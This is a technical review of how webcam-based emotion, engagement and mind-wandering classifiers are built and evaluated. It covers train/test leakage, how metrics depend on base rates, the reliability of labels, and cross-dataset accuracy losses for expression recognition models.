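# How well webcam-based emotion and attention classifiers generalise, and what that means for their validity

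## What do webcam classifiers measure, and how is their accuracy scored?

Webcam-based emotion and attention classifiers take video of a person's face and estimate what the person feels, where the person is looking, or whether the person is paying attention. Their main appeal is that they need no hardware beyond an ordinary laptop with a camera. Eye trackers and brain-wave sensors can give richer signals, but they cost more and work best in a laboratory. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) lists teaching robots, screening for depression and post-traumatic stress, cars and service industries among the uses of face analysis.

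To build a webcam classifier, a developer collects face videos, labels each with the answer the program should give (such as "happy" or "mind wandering") and trains a model on them. The developer then counts how often the model's output matches the labels on videos outside the training data. A model generalises if it stays as accurate when the people, rooms, cameras or tasks change. Published accuracy depends heavily on how much these differed between training and testing, and also on which summary measure the researchers chose.

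### One clip, from pixels to score

Bühler, Bozkir and colleagues (2024), in *From the Lab to the Wild*, built a detector of mind wandering, a shift of attention from the current task to unrelated thoughts. They used ten-second webcam clips of 135 American university students reading a scientific text on a computer. The students pressed a key whenever they noticed that their mind had wandered. Each "wandering" clip ends four seconds before a key press, so that it doesn't show the movement towards the key. At 12.5 frames per second, each clip contains 125 still images.

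The software first finds the face using a detector named RetinaFace, which returns a box around it and five key points. It then aligns and crops the image so that these points always fall in about the same place. If the detector finds no face, there is no score. Bühler and colleagues had to drop 74 of their 3,437 clips for this reason, including 31 of mind-wandering, so their results describe only the moments when the detector worked.

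The software then locates landmarks, a fixed set of points (often 68 or 98) along the eyes, brows, nose, mouth and jaw. For each landmark, OpenFace 3.0, a free toolkit by Hu and colleagues, computes a heatmap, which in effect gives a probability for every position in the image. It then takes the average position, weighted by those probabilities. The pattern of landmarks can also be used to estimate head pose, the angles by which the head turns, nods and tilts.

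Another model estimates action units, which are coded facial muscle movements defined without reference to emotion. For example, AU12 is the code for pulling the lip corners and AU26 for dropping the jaw. The output is either present/absent or an intensity from 0 to 5. Some movements tend to occur together, so OpenFace 3.0 adjusts its internal description of each action unit using similar ones before making a prediction.

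For gaze, the toolkit returns a horizontal and a vertical angle for each eye, which together give a direction in space. Working out which point on the screen the user is looking at also requires the head's position relative to the screen. Webcam trackers usually obtain the mapping from gaze to screen position by calibration, in which the user looks at or clicks on known points.

By now the clip is a table with 125 rows, one per frame, and hundreds of columns. Bühler and colleagues reduce each column to its mean, median, minimum, maximum and standard deviation over the ten seconds. This discards the order of events, so a student whose eyes slowly close and a student who blinks a lot could have the same average eye opening. The team therefore also tried recurrent networks, which process the frames in sequence. Either way, a final classifier turns the features into a score between 0 and 1, and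 the clip counts as mind wandering if the score passes a threshold, by default 0.5.

Only this final stage needs data on mind wandering. The earlier stages are trained on other datasets. In OpenFace 3.0, the action-unit module is trained on two video collections, DISFA and BP4D, the gaze module on two more, and the emotion module on AffectNet, a very large set of face images. Bühler and colleagues also tried taking a network trained on AffectNet to name expressions, removing its last layer, and using the 2,048 unnamed values from the layer before it as features for each frame. Domain shift, a difference between the training data and the data met in use, can therefore enter at any stage, and an error in an early stage carries through to every later one.

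### Four outputs

The same pipeline can end in quite different products:

- Expression classifiers assign a face image or clip to an emotion word. A common list has eight: neutral, happy, sad, surprise, fear, disgust, anger and contempt. Some models also return valence and arousal, two continuous scales from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited. Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026), in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, mention learning analytics, developmental screening and human-robot interaction as current uses with children.
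- Gaze trackers return a point on the screen. Researchers use them to see which part of a page or video someone looks at. According to Bühler and colleagues, consumer webcams can pick up fixations on regions of the screen but not finer measures such as the duration of the jumps between fixations.
- Engagement classifiers rate how involved a learner appears to be in a task, often on four levels. The inputs, as *Do I Have Your Attention* (2023) lists them, are gestures, gaze, head movements and facial expressions. DAiSEE, a much-used collection for this purpose, holds 9,068 clips of about ten seconds from 112 people, according to *ViBED-Net* (2025).
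- Mind-wandering detectors give a yes or no for a stretch of time. Bühler and colleagues have two uses in mind: finding the passages of a course where attention lapses, and prompting a student to return to the task. *Safeguarding Privacy* (2026) rates this as harder than detecting disengagement or boredom, which is plausible, since a student can look straight at the text and think about dinner.

Some of these outputs require more inference from the image than others. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), another toolkit, separates observable behaviour (landmarks, action units, expressions) from internal states that software infers from behaviour (valence, arousal, pain). It counts expressions as observable, which is right if "happy" describes the shape of a face, but "happy" is a bigger claim if it means that the person is happy.

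### What the test holds back

The same classifier can look excellent or nearly useless depending on which data its developers reserve for the test. From mildest to most severe, the usual designs are these:

- In a random split of frames, the developer pools the frames of all the people and puts, say, 80% into training and 20% into the test.
- In a person-independent test, nobody who appears in the training data appears in the test data. Researchers often rotate through the sample, holding out one group or one person at a time, and average the results.
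- In a cross-dataset test, the test data come from a different project, with its own camera, instructions and labelling rules. *Deep Insights of Learning based Micro Expression Recognition* (2022) has the same three-step scheme for faces, from person-dependent to cross-dataset.
- In a cross-setting test, the circumstances of use change too: from laboratory to home, from one task to another, or from one country to another.

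Bühler and colleagues ran a test that was both cross-dataset and cross-setting. They trained on the American readers in the laboratory and tested on 15 Korean students who watched a lecture at home. The labels also changed, because the Korean students answered a prompt every 40 seconds instead of reporting lapses on their own. A real product would face similar changes, but if accuracy fell in this test, researchers couldn't tell which change was responsible.

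The ranking is a rule of thumb, since it assumes test material of similar difficulty. Posed faces, for example, are easy to classify. Hallmen and colleagues tested EmoNet, an expression classifier trained on the AffectNet image collection, and measured an accuracy of 0.96 on posed studio photographs of children from another project, but 0.59 on AffectNet's own validation images.

A random split of frames is a weak test because it mostly measures how well the classifier recognises near-duplicates. Neighbouring frames in our ten-second clip are 0.08 seconds apart and look almost identical. If a random 80% of the frames go into training, the chance that a test frame has at least one immediate neighbour in the training set is 1 − 0.2², or 96%.

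Splitting the data by clip removes duplicates between the training and test sets, but the same people still appear in both. Suppose ten students contribute the same number of clips. For five of them, 80% of clips are labelled "mind wandering"; for the other five, 20% are. A model could recognise each student by their glasses, hairline or bookshelf and output that student's more frequent label, without measuring attention at all. It would be right 80% of the time on a random split, but its expected accuracy on an eleventh student would be 50%, because it would have learned nothing that applies to them. This kind of contamination, in which information about the test data gets into training, is called leakage.

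The effect on real data can be as large as in the toy example. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) compares two ways of splitting voice recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease into training and test sets, with everything else unchanged. The ROC-AUC (the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing) was 0.892 when recordings were split at random and 0.693 when no person appeared in both sets. For mind wandering detected from brain waves, Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings*, got 0.591 at best on new people, while the original study had reported 0.876 with the same people in both sets. These two mind-wandering studies used different models, so the split may not explain the whole gap.

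The loss is sometimes much smaller for faces. In *DeepFN* (2021), action-unit models averaged 60.3% with data from the person being tested and 55% without it. A likely reason is that each person in the Parkinson's data has one fixed label, so a model can get the answer right by recognising the voice, whereas each face in an action-unit dataset makes many movements. The loss for mind wandering and engagement is probably in between, because some students lose attention far more often than others.

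Average accuracy can also hide large differences between people. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) uses a constructed data set of 30 people with 20 samples each, where accuracy is 97.0% with a random split and 71.0% when one person is left out at a time. The 71.0% is an average of individual accuracies that range from 50% to 95%.

Researchers have known for years that a random split can inflate accuracy by putting the same people in training and test. *Keep Your AI-es on the Road* (2020), a study of camera images of 26 drivers, got results "that seemed too good" from a random split and switched to holding out all the images of five drivers. *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (2019) reported that overlapping time windows inflate the random-split result further, because two windows can share some of the same seconds. Studies have continued to make the mistake.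 *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) critiques a gesture study that split its video frames at random, and Bodonhelyi and colleagues name five mind-wandering studies from 2019 to 2024 that had the same participants in training and test.

Test data can leak into a model's development even when the training and test sets contain different people. Varanka, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis*, examined public code for recognising micro-expressions, which are involuntary facial movements that last half a second at most. In several projects, the developers had trained a model for many rounds and kept the version from whichever round scored best on the test data. Methods that had appeared to reach an F1 score near 80 out of 100 scored about 50 after Varanka and colleagues corrected this.

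Testing a classifier on people who also appear in its training data is appropriate only for a product that collects labelled data from each user before it starts. Even then, the test data should come from a later session, not from frames between the training frames.

### Reading the scores

Suppose 30 of 100 clips are labelled "mind wandering". The base rate, the share of cases in which the state is present, is then 0.30. A classifier flags 40 clips, 20 of them correctly. It misses the other 10 mind-wandering clips and correctly leaves 50 clips unflagged.

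Suppose a classifier flags 40 of 100 clips as "wandering", and 20 of the 30 clips that really show wandering are among them. Accuracy is the share of all clips it classifies correctly, here 70%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 20 of 40. Recall is the share of wandering clips it catches, 20 of 30. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. Macro-averaged F1 is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for all classes, here "wandering" (0.57) and "on task" (0.77). Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance and equals (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). Because the classifier flags 40% of clips and 30% really show wandering, the expected agreement is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54, so kappa is 0.16/0.46, or 0.35.

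Two rules that ignore the video altogether make a useful comparison:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Macro-F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Never "mind wandering" | 0.70 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Always "mind wandering" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0 |

When the state being detected is rare, a classifier can have the same accuracy as a rule that never flags anything. Similarly, a model that classifies eight emotions can do well on the common expressions and fail on the rare ones. On one set of child photographs, Hallmen and colleagues found that EmoNet had an accuracy of 0.67 but a macro-F1 of 0.46. Varanka and colleagues warn that researchers compute F1 in several ways, sometimes without saying which, so F1 scores from different papers may not be comparable.

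All the measures in the table depend on the threshold, but two others use the raw scores. ROC-AUC summarises how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones over all thresholds, and a classifier that gives every case the same score gets exactly 0.5 whatever the base rate. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) summarises precision at every level of recall. Guessing gives an AUC-PR equal to the base rate (*Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees*, 2020), so an AUC-PR of 0.30 is no better than guessing when the base rate is 0.30, but a real improvement when it is 0.17.

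The bottom row of the table matters most for mind wandering, where F1 is the customary headline number. If a rule flags everything, its precision equals the base rate p and its recall is 1, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

A classifier that flags every case has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the base rate. That is 0.46 at p = 0.30 and 0.29 at p = 0.17, the base rates in the American and Korean data of Bühler and colleagues, and it would be 0.67 at p = 0.50. The ROC-AUC is 0.5 at every base rate. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that flagging every case gives the highest expected F1 when a classifier's scores carry no information. A developer who tunes the threshold of a weak model for F1 will therefore tend to flag nearly every case.

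Many papers use a more lenient baseline, a rule that flags cases at random at the rate they really occur, p. *MoVa* (2025) shows in a short derivation that this rule's precision, recall and F1 all equal p, so at p = 0.30 the baseline F1 is 0.30 instead of 0.46. The choice of baseline changes the improvement above chance, which researchers often report as (actual − chance) / (perfect − chance). An F1 of 0.44 at p = 0.30 is 20% above chance by the more lenient baseline and 4% below chance by the stricter one.

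A classifier that scores below the stricter baseline may still be informative. At a base rate of p = 0.30, one that catches 40% of wandering clips and wrongly flags 20% of the others has an F1 of 0.43, below the 0.46 achieved by flagging every clip. Yet its flags carry information, because it flags wandering clips twice as often as the others. A model can also score higher on F1 while ranking clips barely better than chance. In the benchmark of Bodonhelyi and colleagues, a webcam-gaze model reached an F1 of 0.53 with a recall of 0.90 but a ROC-AUC of only 0.51. F1 is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate and a ranking measure such as ROC-AUC.

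Base rates also affect scores when a classifier is used on new data. Precision depends on the base rate but recall doesn't, as *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) shows in general. If the classifier in the table keeps the same hit and false-alarm rates in a group where p is 0.17, its precision drops from 0.50 to 0.32 and its F1 from 0.57 to 0.44, though its ability to tell the two states apart hasn't changed. Part of any fall in F1 between two datasets may therefore come from a difference in base rates.

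Continuous outputs need other measures. For valence and arousal the standard is the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which *Lightweight Models for Emotional Analysis in Video* (2025) gives as

CCC = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²),

where ρ is the ordinary correlation between predictions and labels, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations and μ₁ and μ₂ their means. Unlike ordinary correlation, it penalises a wrong level or spread. If predictions follow the labels perfectly but sit one standard deviation too high, ρ is 1 and the CCC is 0.67. For gaze, researchers report spatial accuracy, the distance between where a person looks and where the tracker puts the gaze, in centimetres or in degrees of visual angle. At 60 cm from the screen, one degree is about one centimetre.

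### Reproducing labels and measuring a state

These scores all compare a classifier's outputs with labels, which may come from an actor's instruction, an observer's impression or the filmed person's own report, and these sources do not always agree. Whether a score also reflects the person's state is a question of validity, the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a score. Varanka and colleagues demonstrated the difference in a small experiment, using a classifier to predict the emotion label of each micro-expression from the action units that human coders had recorded. In two collections with labels derived from action units by rule, it reached a perfect F1 of 100. With the participants' self-reported emotions as labels, it reached 34.9 in one collection and 32.3 in the other, even though it was tested on its training data. The perfect score shows that the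 classifier recovered the labelling rule, but does not show what anyone felt. The problem is harder for mind wandering because, as Bodonhelyi and colleagues point out, there is no objective behavioural or neural marker to check the self-reports against. A detector could match every key press in a test set and still detect only the moments when people notice that they have drifted.

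## Where do the labels come from, and how far do they agree?

Work on student emotion has usually relied on one of three kinds of label, according to Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues (2024), in *Says Who?*: the students' own reports, classroom observations, or sensor recordings that somebody labels afterwards. Expression research adds actors who pose on request. In every case a human supplies the answer, and what the label means depends on what that person could see or know:

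- An actor's instruction records which expression somebody asked for. The actor need not feel anything.
- A judgement of a still image, by a crowd worker or a hired annotator, records what a face looks like to a stranger who doesn't know what happened before or after.
- A trained observer's rating records how well someone's visible behaviour fits a written description.
- A self-rating records how people describe their own state over some period, often from memory.
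- A thought probe interrupts the task and asks where the person's attention was just then. The key presses that Bühler and colleagues used instead record only the lapses that readers notice themselves. *Individualized pattern recognition for detecting mind wandering from EEG during live lectures* describes probes as the most common way to decide which stretches of a recording count as mind wandering.

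Labelling varies a lot even within one category. *Inconsistencies in the Definition and Annotation of Student Engagement in Virtual Learning* (2022) reviewed 30 engagement datasets and found that their definitions and labelling protocols were inconsistent and mostly did not match what educational psychologists mean by engagement. Two engagement classifiers may therefore have learned to predict quite different things.

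### Expressions in still images

*AffectNet* (2017) describes an image collection gathered by sending 1,250 emotion-related queries in six languages to three search engines. Its creators hired and trained 12 annotators to label 450,000 of the faces, but time and money allowed only one annotator per image. The annotators chose among the usual eight expressions plus "none", "uncertain" and "non-face". The search terms would have made poor labels, because annotators saw disgust in only 2.7% of the images that the disgust queries returned and happiness in 33% of them.

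To measure agreement, the team had two annotators independently label 36,000 images without seeing the search term. They chose the same category for 60.7% of the images. When one annotator chose "happy", the other did too in 79.6% of cases, but for "neutral" the figure was 50.8%. Some of this disagreement is about whether the face shows any of the eight expressions. Excluding images that the other annotator put in the three extra categories raises agreement to 86% for "happy" and 62% for "neutral".

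The "none" category matters most for measuring attention because it covers bored, tired, confused and focused faces. When one annotator chose "none", the other agreed in 9.6% of cases and more often chose "neutral" (22.6%), "anger" (16.9%) or "sad" (14.5%).

For the continuous scales, the concordance correlation between annotators was 0.82 for valence and 0.55 for arousal. On images where they had chosen the same emotion category, it was 0.95 and 0.75. But the labelling software warned annotators whenever their valence or arousal rating fell outside a preset region for the chosen emotion, and these warnings probably produced some of that agreement.

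RAF-DB, another widely used collection, has far fewer images (29,672), but many more people labelled each one (about 40), so individual mistakes can average out. *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* (Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and colleagues, 2025) compares 24 expression datasets and reports that those made under controlled conditions have cleaner labels but less variety than the large internet collections.

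### Engagement rated by observers

To build the DAiSEE dataset, Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues (2016) filmed students watching an educational and a recreational video, and cut the recordings into clips. Ten crowd workers rated each clip for engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration on a four-level scale. The scale had no neutral option, because workers in early trials tended to pick it when unsure.

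Two groups of three psychologists agreed on reference labels for 1,157 clips. Gupta and colleagues discarded every worker whose agreement with these labels was below 0.5 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They also dropped every clip with fewer than four remaining votes, which removed more than a quarter of the original 12,583. They combined the remaining votes with the Dawid-Skene algorithm. It estimates the most likely answer for each clip, uses those answers to estimate each worker's error rate, re-estimates the answers with those error rates, and repeats until the results settle.

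The final labels match the psychologists' on 70% of the reference clips, but the team had kept only the workers who agreed with those same psychologists, which weakens this evidence. In a second check, ten lay viewers saw 100 clips with their labels, and the majority accepted the labels on 84, though accepting a label is an easier test than choosing one. The engagement labels also bunch at the top of the scale, with 61 clips labelled "very low", 459 "low", and the other 94% "high" or "very high".

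*Do I Have Your Attention* introduced EngageNet, a dataset of 11,311 ten-second clips of 127 people. Three expert annotators gave each clip one of four engagement levels, defined mostly by visible behaviour. For example, "highly engaged" people look fully attentive to the screen, while "barely engaged" people fidget or hardly open their eyes. Each clip received the majority label, and an academic expert settled cases where all three annotators chose different labels. Weighted kappas between pairs of annotators were 0.73, 0.77 and 0.79.

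Those values sound high, but they don't say how often two annotators chose the same level. With the quadratic weights used here, and the levels numbered 0 to 3,

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference expected by chance).

Given how often each level occurs in EngageNet, the mean squared difference between two annotators expected by chance is about 2.67. If they disagreed on half of all clips, but never by more than one level, their mean squared difference would be 0.5 and their weighted kappa would be 1 − 0.5/2.67, or 0.81. The published kappas are therefore compatible with exact agreement on only about half the clips.

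In *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis*, Vedernikov, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked ten people with experience in emotion analysis to rate 50 EngageNet clips, using the guidelines of the dataset's creators. Their ratings matched the dataset's label exactly 46.25% of the time and were within one level of it 88.75% of the time. So people can mostly tell an absorbed student from one who has given up, but the boundaries between neighbouring levels are largely a matter of convention.

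*Knowing Your Annotator* (2023) had 20 annotators rate the engagement of gameplay videos, and found that trained annotators were more reliable than the best untrained crowd workers. The older labels are still in use, however. *PriorNet* (2026), an engagement model, uses both DAiSEE and EngageNet as benchmarks.

### Asking the person

PAFE is the set of Korean home-lecture recordings on which Bühler and colleagues tested their detector. To label them, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Mind-Wandering with Facial Videos in Online Lectures*, played a sound 88 times during a one-hour lecture. Each time, participants pressed a key for "focused", "not focused" or "skip" to describe the moment just before the sound. The 40-second interval was a compromise, because frequent probes can make people self-conscious about their mental state and infrequent ones yield too little data to train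 a model.

A second rater can't check such an answer, but video can contradict it. Lee and colleagues noticed that a few participants had pressed "focused" while asleep, so two of the researchers used the recordings to code participants as awake or drowsy. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, was 0.76. The team removed anyone who was drowsy but "focused" at more than 10% of probes, and only the drowsy moments for everyone else. They also excluded two people who had reported being focused less than 40% of the time, and people with poor video or inaccurate gaze calibration.

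After exclusions, 15 of the 37 people who finished the experiment remained, with 1,100 usable answers. The PAFE labels are self-reports that observers have filtered. The exclusions make the labels more trustworthy, but they also remove some of the least attentive people, whom a real product would have to handle.

The wording of the question matters too. *EduGage* (Leng, Eyal and colleagues, 2026) had 16 students rate from 1 to 5 how difficult it had been to pay attention during the past minute of a video. It did not ask how hard they were concentrating, because an absorbed student and a struggling one could both give a high answer. The paper still doesn't treat the ratings as a measure of engagement itself, since a student can be deeply engaged with demanding material and find it hard to stay focused.

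### How noisy labels limit a score

Suppose a label has two possible values and annotators pick the wrong one 15% of the time, at random. A perfect classifier would then match only 85% of the labels, a limit often called the noise ceiling. A classifier that is right 90% of the time would match 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 78%, where the second term counts the cases in which the classifier and the annotator make the same mistake.

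Two such annotators agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of cases, which is below the 85% ceiling for a perfect classifier. A model can therefore score above the human agreement rate without being better than a human at the task.

AffectNet's agreement rate of 60.7% gives a rough ceiling in the same way. If every image has one right category, and annotators find it equally often and make independent errors spread evenly over the other categories, each annotator must be right about 78% of the time (0.78² ≈ 0.61). A perfect classifier would then score about 78% against one annotator's labels. The assumption of one right category is doubtful for ambiguous faces, so the figure is only a guide.

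Using more annotators raises the accuracy a perfect classifier could score against their labels, if their errors are independent. If each annotator is wrong 15% of the time, the majority of three is wrong in 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ ≈ 6% of cases, so a perfect classifier could score 94%.

Errors that annotators share are worse, because voting doesn't remove them and they don't show up in agreement statistics. In a hypothetical set of 100 clips of students, 50 students are paying attention. Ten of the attentive students are looking down at their notes, and 20 of the inattentive ones are staring at the screen. If every annotator labels a student "attentive" when the student faces the screen, the annotators agree perfectly. A model that detects only where the student is looking would then score 100% against these labels, even though it is right about attention in only 70 clips. A model that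 detected attention perfectly would score only 70%.

Something similar may be happening with EngageNet. Vedernikov and colleagues report that a trained model matched 68.9% of the validation labels, against 46.25% for their ten human raters. The model was trained on thousands of clips rated under the same procedure, so it could learn where EngageNet's annotators draw the line between "engaged" and "highly engaged". The outside raters had only written guidelines. The comparison is loose, though, because the humans rated 50 clips and the model 1,071, and because labelling every clip "highly engaged" would match 49% of the labels in the full dataset.

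### Observers against self-reports

The obvious way to look for shared errors is to compare observers' ratings with those of the people they observe, at the same moments. Engagement researchers have often not done this even when they could. The EngageNet team asked participants to rate their own engagement after each video, but the dataset paper compares the annotators' labels with answers to two quiz questions per video, not with these ratings. "Highly engaged" viewers did best on the quiz and "not engaged" viewers worst, but the "barely engaged" did better than the "engaged". The team attributed this to the small number of "barely engaged" cases and ran no significance tests.

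For mind wandering, *Can Computers Outperform Humans in Detecting User Zone-Outs?* (2022) used video of people's faces and upper bodies from the ten seconds before they reported that their mind had wandered. A machine-learning model was about as accurate as the pooled judgements of human observers. Observers are therefore an unpromising replacement for self-reports of mind wandering. In PAFE, observers were right and self-reports wrong about participants who were asleep, but mind wandering often doesn't show on the face the way drowsiness does.

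The best evidence in favour of observers comes from a classroom study. In *Attentive or Not?*, Goldberg and colleagues developed a manual rating system for visible engagement and tested it on recordings of three university statistics seminars, with 52 students. Trained raters watched one student at a time and used a joystick to rate their engagement every second, from −2 (disrupting the class) to +2 (for example, explaining the material to others). The raters didn't know the students' test results or questionnaire answers. Three raters covered each session, and their intraclass correlation, which measures how closely individual raters' scores match, averaged 0.65.

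The ratings correlated with students' later reports of their cognitive engagement, involvement and interest, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.62. They also predicted scores on a knowledge test after the session, even when the researchers controlled for characteristics such as cognitive ability and prior interest. These results support the ratings much better than agreement between raters alone would. But the comparison used each student's average over a whole session, so it shows that raters could tell which students were more engaged but not whether they could tell when a student was engaged.

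Observer labels also have practical advantages. Collecting them doesn't interrupt the learner, several people can rate the same clip, and a researcher can train raters until they agree. If a product claims only to measure visible behaviour, such as facing the screen or handling a phone, observers are the natural source of labels. A classroom teacher also has to rely on what is visible.

The same label becomes a problem when it is used to measure attention or mental effort. A learner can look attentive while thinking of something else, and Leng and colleagues note that others show little outward response while working through something difficult. A steady gaze at the screen fits EngageNet's definition of "highly engaged" whatever the student is thinking about. Vedernikov and colleagues found that many clips with this label show people quietly watching or reading, with a steady gaze and little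 facial movement. More careful raters would not solve this, because the missing information isn't in the video.

A model trained to reproduce good observer ratings may not predict learning, even if the ratings do. Goldberg and colleagues trained a model on their ratings of the 30 students whose faces the software could track. Its estimates from head pose and gaze correlated at 0.61 with the human ratings, and adding the behaviour of the student in the next seat raised this correlation. Yet the improved model's estimates correlated at only 0.08 with the knowledge test. With 30 students, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.29 to 0.43, so the estimates may predict learning to some extent, as the human ratings did, or not at all.

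## How much accuracy do expression classifiers lose on a new set of faces?

Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026), in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, trained three expression classifiers on each of three large collections of internet photographs and tested every version on all three. Classifiers trained on one collection and tested on another scored, on average, 17 percentage points lower than the same designs trained and tested on the second collection. The loss ranged from 5 to 26 points.

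The three classifiers are neural networks called POSTER++, DAN and DMUE. The developers of each had presented it as the most accurate of its time. They choose among seven expressions (the usual eight without contempt) from a single image. The collections were a reduced version of AffectNet with 291,651 images, the much smaller RAF-DB, and ExpW ("Expressions in the Wild") with 91,793, some of whose faces are only 23 pixels wide. These are the results for POSTER++, the best of the three, with accuracy first and macro-F1 in brackets:

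| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 0.67 (0.67) | 0.75 (0.63) | 0.54 (0.39) |
| RAF-DB | 0.49 (0.47) | 0.92 (0.87) | 0.52 (0.39) |
| ExpW | 0.42 (0.36) | 0.77 (0.59) | 0.73 (0.50) |

AffectNet is hard for every model, and even the one trained on it scores only 0.67. This is partly why the version trained on RAF-DB seems to do worst, falling from 0.92 on RAF-DB to 0.49 on AffectNet and 0.52 on ExpW. Its AffectNet score is 43 points below its RAF-DB score, but only 18 points below that of the model trained on AffectNet. The AffectNet version scores higher on RAF-DB (0.75) than on AffectNet, but is still 17 points behind the model trained on RAF-DB.

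The choice of comparison therefore matters. *A Deeper Look at Facial Expression Dataset Bias* (2019) tests one model on its own dataset and on the others, and reports the percentage drop, on the grounds that raw accuracies mean little when datasets differ in difficulty. Gaya-Morey and colleagues instead divide a model's F1 on a new dataset by the F1 of models trained on that dataset. By this measure, POSTER++ keeps 70% of the attainable score when trained on RAF-DB and tested on AffectNet, and 72% in the reverse direction. The relative losses are therefore similar, although the raw accuracies, 0.49 and 0.75, are very different.

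Macro-F1 is lower than accuracy on RAF-DB and ExpW because the classifiers do badly on the rare expressions. In RAF-DB's training images, only 2.3% of faces are labelled "fear". If the test set has the same share, a classifier that missed every fearful face but got all the others right would lose 2.3 points of accuracy but at least 14 points of macro-F1, because one of the seven scores in the average would be zero. On AffectNet the two measures are nearly equal, probably because its standard validation set has the same number of images for each expression. Jamróz and colleagues conclude that developers who report accuracy alone hide how weak their models are on fear, sadness and disgust.

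### An earlier test with twelve datasets

*Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models* (Suresh, Yeo and Ong, 2021) measured this loss using six laboratory datasets and six "in-the-wild" ones drawn from web searches, films and YouTube. Guessing among seven expressions would give 14.3% accuracy. The network averaged 76.4% when trained and tested on parts of the same dataset, but 42.0% when trained on one dataset and tested on another. When trained on eleven datasets and tested on the twelfth, it averaged 65.6%, which is 10.8 points below the same-dataset average.

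The 42.0% includes models trained on very few images. A model trained only on the 170 training images from JAFFE, a set of posed photographs of ten Japanese women, averaged 28% accuracy on the other eleven datasets. A model trained on AffectNet's 227,120 training images averaged 64%, and adding the ten remaining datasets raised this only to 67%. Across all the results, accuracy on new datasets was about 10 points higher for each tenfold increase in training images.

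The 10.8-point loss is very uneven across datasets. Accuracy fell by 39 points on JAFFE and 49 on GEMEP, a set of videos of ten actors, but by only about 4 points on average on the other ten datasets. The JAFFE and GEMEP figures are uncertain because the test sets contained only 22 and 27 images, respectively. Suresh and colleagues also took a frame from about every half second of the GEMEP videos and split the frames into training and test sets, but they don't describe separating them by person. If the same actors were in both sets, leakage inflated the score for models trained and tested on GEMEP and made the loss look larger than it was. GEMEP is still hard for models trained on other datasets, which reached only 35% accuracy even with eleven training datasets.

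Five years of better networks seem to have raised accuracy more on the dataset a network was trained on than on other datasets. When both networks are trained and tested on the same dataset, POSTER++ beats the older one by 11 points on AffectNet and by 7 points on RAF-DB. However, it is only 4 points better when they are trained on RAF-DB and tested on AffectNet, and it is 5 points worse when they are trained on AffectNet and tested on RAF-DB. The comparison is rough because the two teams prepared their images differently, but it suggests that a higher score on a familiar benchmark is weak evidence of higher accuracy on new faces.

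Suresh and colleagues also tested three commercial services. Amazon Rekognition, Face++ and Microsoft Azure scored on average 30, 25 and 17 points below the models trained on each dataset. Part of this gap comes from mismatched outputs. Rekognition had no "neutral" category, so it got every neutral face wrong, and neutral faces made up 41% of one test set. Face++ failed to find a face in 68% of the images in another test set. Azure's average covers only seven datasets, because Microsoft withdrew its emotion service in June 2022, during the study. One of its stated reasons was that the link between expression and emotion does not generalise across uses, regions and demographic groups.

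FaceReader 9, a newer product, did no better. In *Zero-Shot Evaluation of Commercial Software*, Salas Cáceres, Lorenzo Navarro and colleagues (2026) ran it without retraining on two video collections, RAVDESS and CREMA-D. FaceReader was close to chance on the harder collection, and publicly available research models, including some that look at one still image at a time, beat it on every measure.

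### Why accuracy falls

Datasets differ in how often each expression occurs. In RAF-DB's training images, "surprise" is 4.6 times as common as "fear" (10.5% against 2.3%), while in FER-2013, another internet collection, "fear" is more common (14.3% against 11.0%). A face with raised brows and an open mouth might fit both labels equally well. A model trained on RAF-DB should call it surprise, because that is the correct label for 82% of such faces in RAF-DB, while a model trained on FER-2013 should call it fear. Each model has learned its own data correctly but would mislabel most such faces in the other dataset.

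The recurring confusions fit this account. When Jamróz and colleagues tested POSTER++ on AffectNet, the version trained on RAF-DB most often mixed up surprise with fear, and sadness with neutral and disgust. The version trained on ExpW, which has many neutral faces, applied the "neutral" label too often and was worst on anger, disgust and fear, the rarest expressions in its training data. The frequency of each expression in the training data can't fully explain these confusions, though, because human observers also confuse fear with surprise.

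A different mix of expressions can also change overall accuracy, even if the classifier recognises each expression as well as before. A classifier that recognises 94% of happy faces and 20% of all others would score 35% on a test with equal numbers of five expressions. It would score 55% if 47% of the faces were happy, as in AffectNet's training data. To remove this effect, Ipinze Tutuianu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a test set with 300 images of each of seven expressions for *Benchmarking deep Facial Expression Recognition*.

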